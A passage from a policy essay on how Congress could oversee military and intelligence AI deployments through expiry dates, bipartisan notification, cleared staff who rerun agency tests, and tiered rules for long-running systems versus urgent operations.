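Expiry dates sometimes do end government powers. In March 2020, three FBI surveillance powers created after September 11 lapsed because the House, the Senate and President Trump could not agree on a renewal, although the FBI could still use them in investigations that had already begun. More often, Congress renews expiring powers at the last minute because members don't want to be blamed for a gap. They may then vote to extend an AI program without reading about how it has performed.

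Officials can also dispute when a deadline falls. In 2026, Pete Hegseth claimed that a ceasefire had paused the 60-day limit on the war with Iran. A law on AI would need to set a fixed calendar date for the authority to expire. It should also end the authority early if the agency makes a major change to the system. Otherwise, an agency could replace the model the day after renewal and use the new one for a year before Congress had to vote on it.

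### Both parties, and someone who understands the system

The easiest reform would be to require officials who tell one party's leaders about a sensitive operation or AI deployment to tell their counterparts in the other party at the same time. The covert action statute already has this effect, but the rules for open attacks do not. The change would take almost no time and add only a few people to those who know. After January it would protect Republicans too, since they will be the minority. However, it would do little to improve the quality of the notice, and telling eight people instead of four helps little if the notice leaves them confused.

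That problem is worse for AI than for most covert action. Snider writes that members engage with covert action more than with other intelligence work because it calls for political judgments, and they "do not have to master volumes of technical data". A member can form an opinion on arming a rebel group without knowing how a rifle works, but to judge whether an AI agent will stay inside its assigned networks, someone has to understand the tests.

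Members have a good precedent for sending staff to check on a covert program. In 1984, senators worried that weapons the CIA was supplying to Afghan guerrillas were being diverted on the way, so a committee staffer went to Pakistan to trace the supply line. CIA officers strongly objected that this could damage the operation, but they allowed it. An AI specialist with a clearance could similarly rerun an agency's tests or search a system's logs.

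Deeks's joint committee could provide such staff permanently. Experienced staff may be the only people who remember what an agency promised, because the House limits most members of its intelligence committee to about eight years. Congress could instead hire outside evaluators, who would have more current skills but might also work for the companies whose systems they were testing. Either way, the statute would have to give the staff or evaluators access to the system itself. Otherwise, officials could cite "due regard" for secret methods and offer only a slide presentation.

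### The executive branch's objections

Presidents would probably object to many of these rules with the same constitutional argument that Reagan's lawyers used to defend his silence about the Iran arms sales. They would have more reason to object to a mandatory waiting period, because it would control when a president could act as well as whom he had to tell.

The objection is much weaker for buying and deploying AI. The Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies, make rules for the armed forces and decide how the government spends money. A president may have a serious claim that Congress cannot delay a hostage rescue by two weeks, but the claim that he has a constitutional right to install a new targeting system without telling anyone seems weaker. A tool already in use during a war falls between these cases, and the courts have given little guidance.

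The operational objections are about leaks, lost partners and speed. When the Church Committee planned a public hearing on Chile in 1975, the Ford administration warned that it would set a precedent and have a "shattering effect" on foreigners' willingness to work with the CIA, according to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents. The committee held the hearing anyway. Foreigners have reason to fear exposure, but this weighs more against a public hearing than against telling a committee in secret. The risk of losing foreign partners also matters less for software that an American company built and American officials run.

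Leaks are still a danger for some AI tools. If an enemy learns which flaws a cyber agent exploits, the enemy can fix them, and a tool that took a year to develop may become useless within a day. A notice could leave out those flaws and still state what the agent may attack, who can stop it and how often it has failed in tests.

### Matching the rule to the deployment

For an AI system that will run for months or years, Congress could reasonably combine a waiting period, a ban on use until notice is given, an expiry date and independent testing. Agencies usually spend longer than 30 days preparing such a system, so the wait could overlap with that work. If the authority lasted a year, members would see results before deciding whether to extend it. Collecting those results would take effort, but the agency ought to be doing it for its own sake.

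A hostage rescue or a raid that depends on the weather needs lighter requirements. A call to leaders of both parties before the operation, with a written report to the full committees within a few days, would leave the president free to act. Expiry dates add nothing to an operation that ends overnight, and outside evaluators could not get security clearances in time.

An urgent operation may also rely on AI, as the raid on Maduro reportedly did. The waiting period should apply to the AI system rather than to each operation, so that commanders could use a tool immediately if Congress had already received notice of it for that kind of work. If they wanted to use an unreported tool, or to give a reported one a more dangerous job, the president could sign an emergency waiver and tell the eight congressional leaders which tests the military had skipped.
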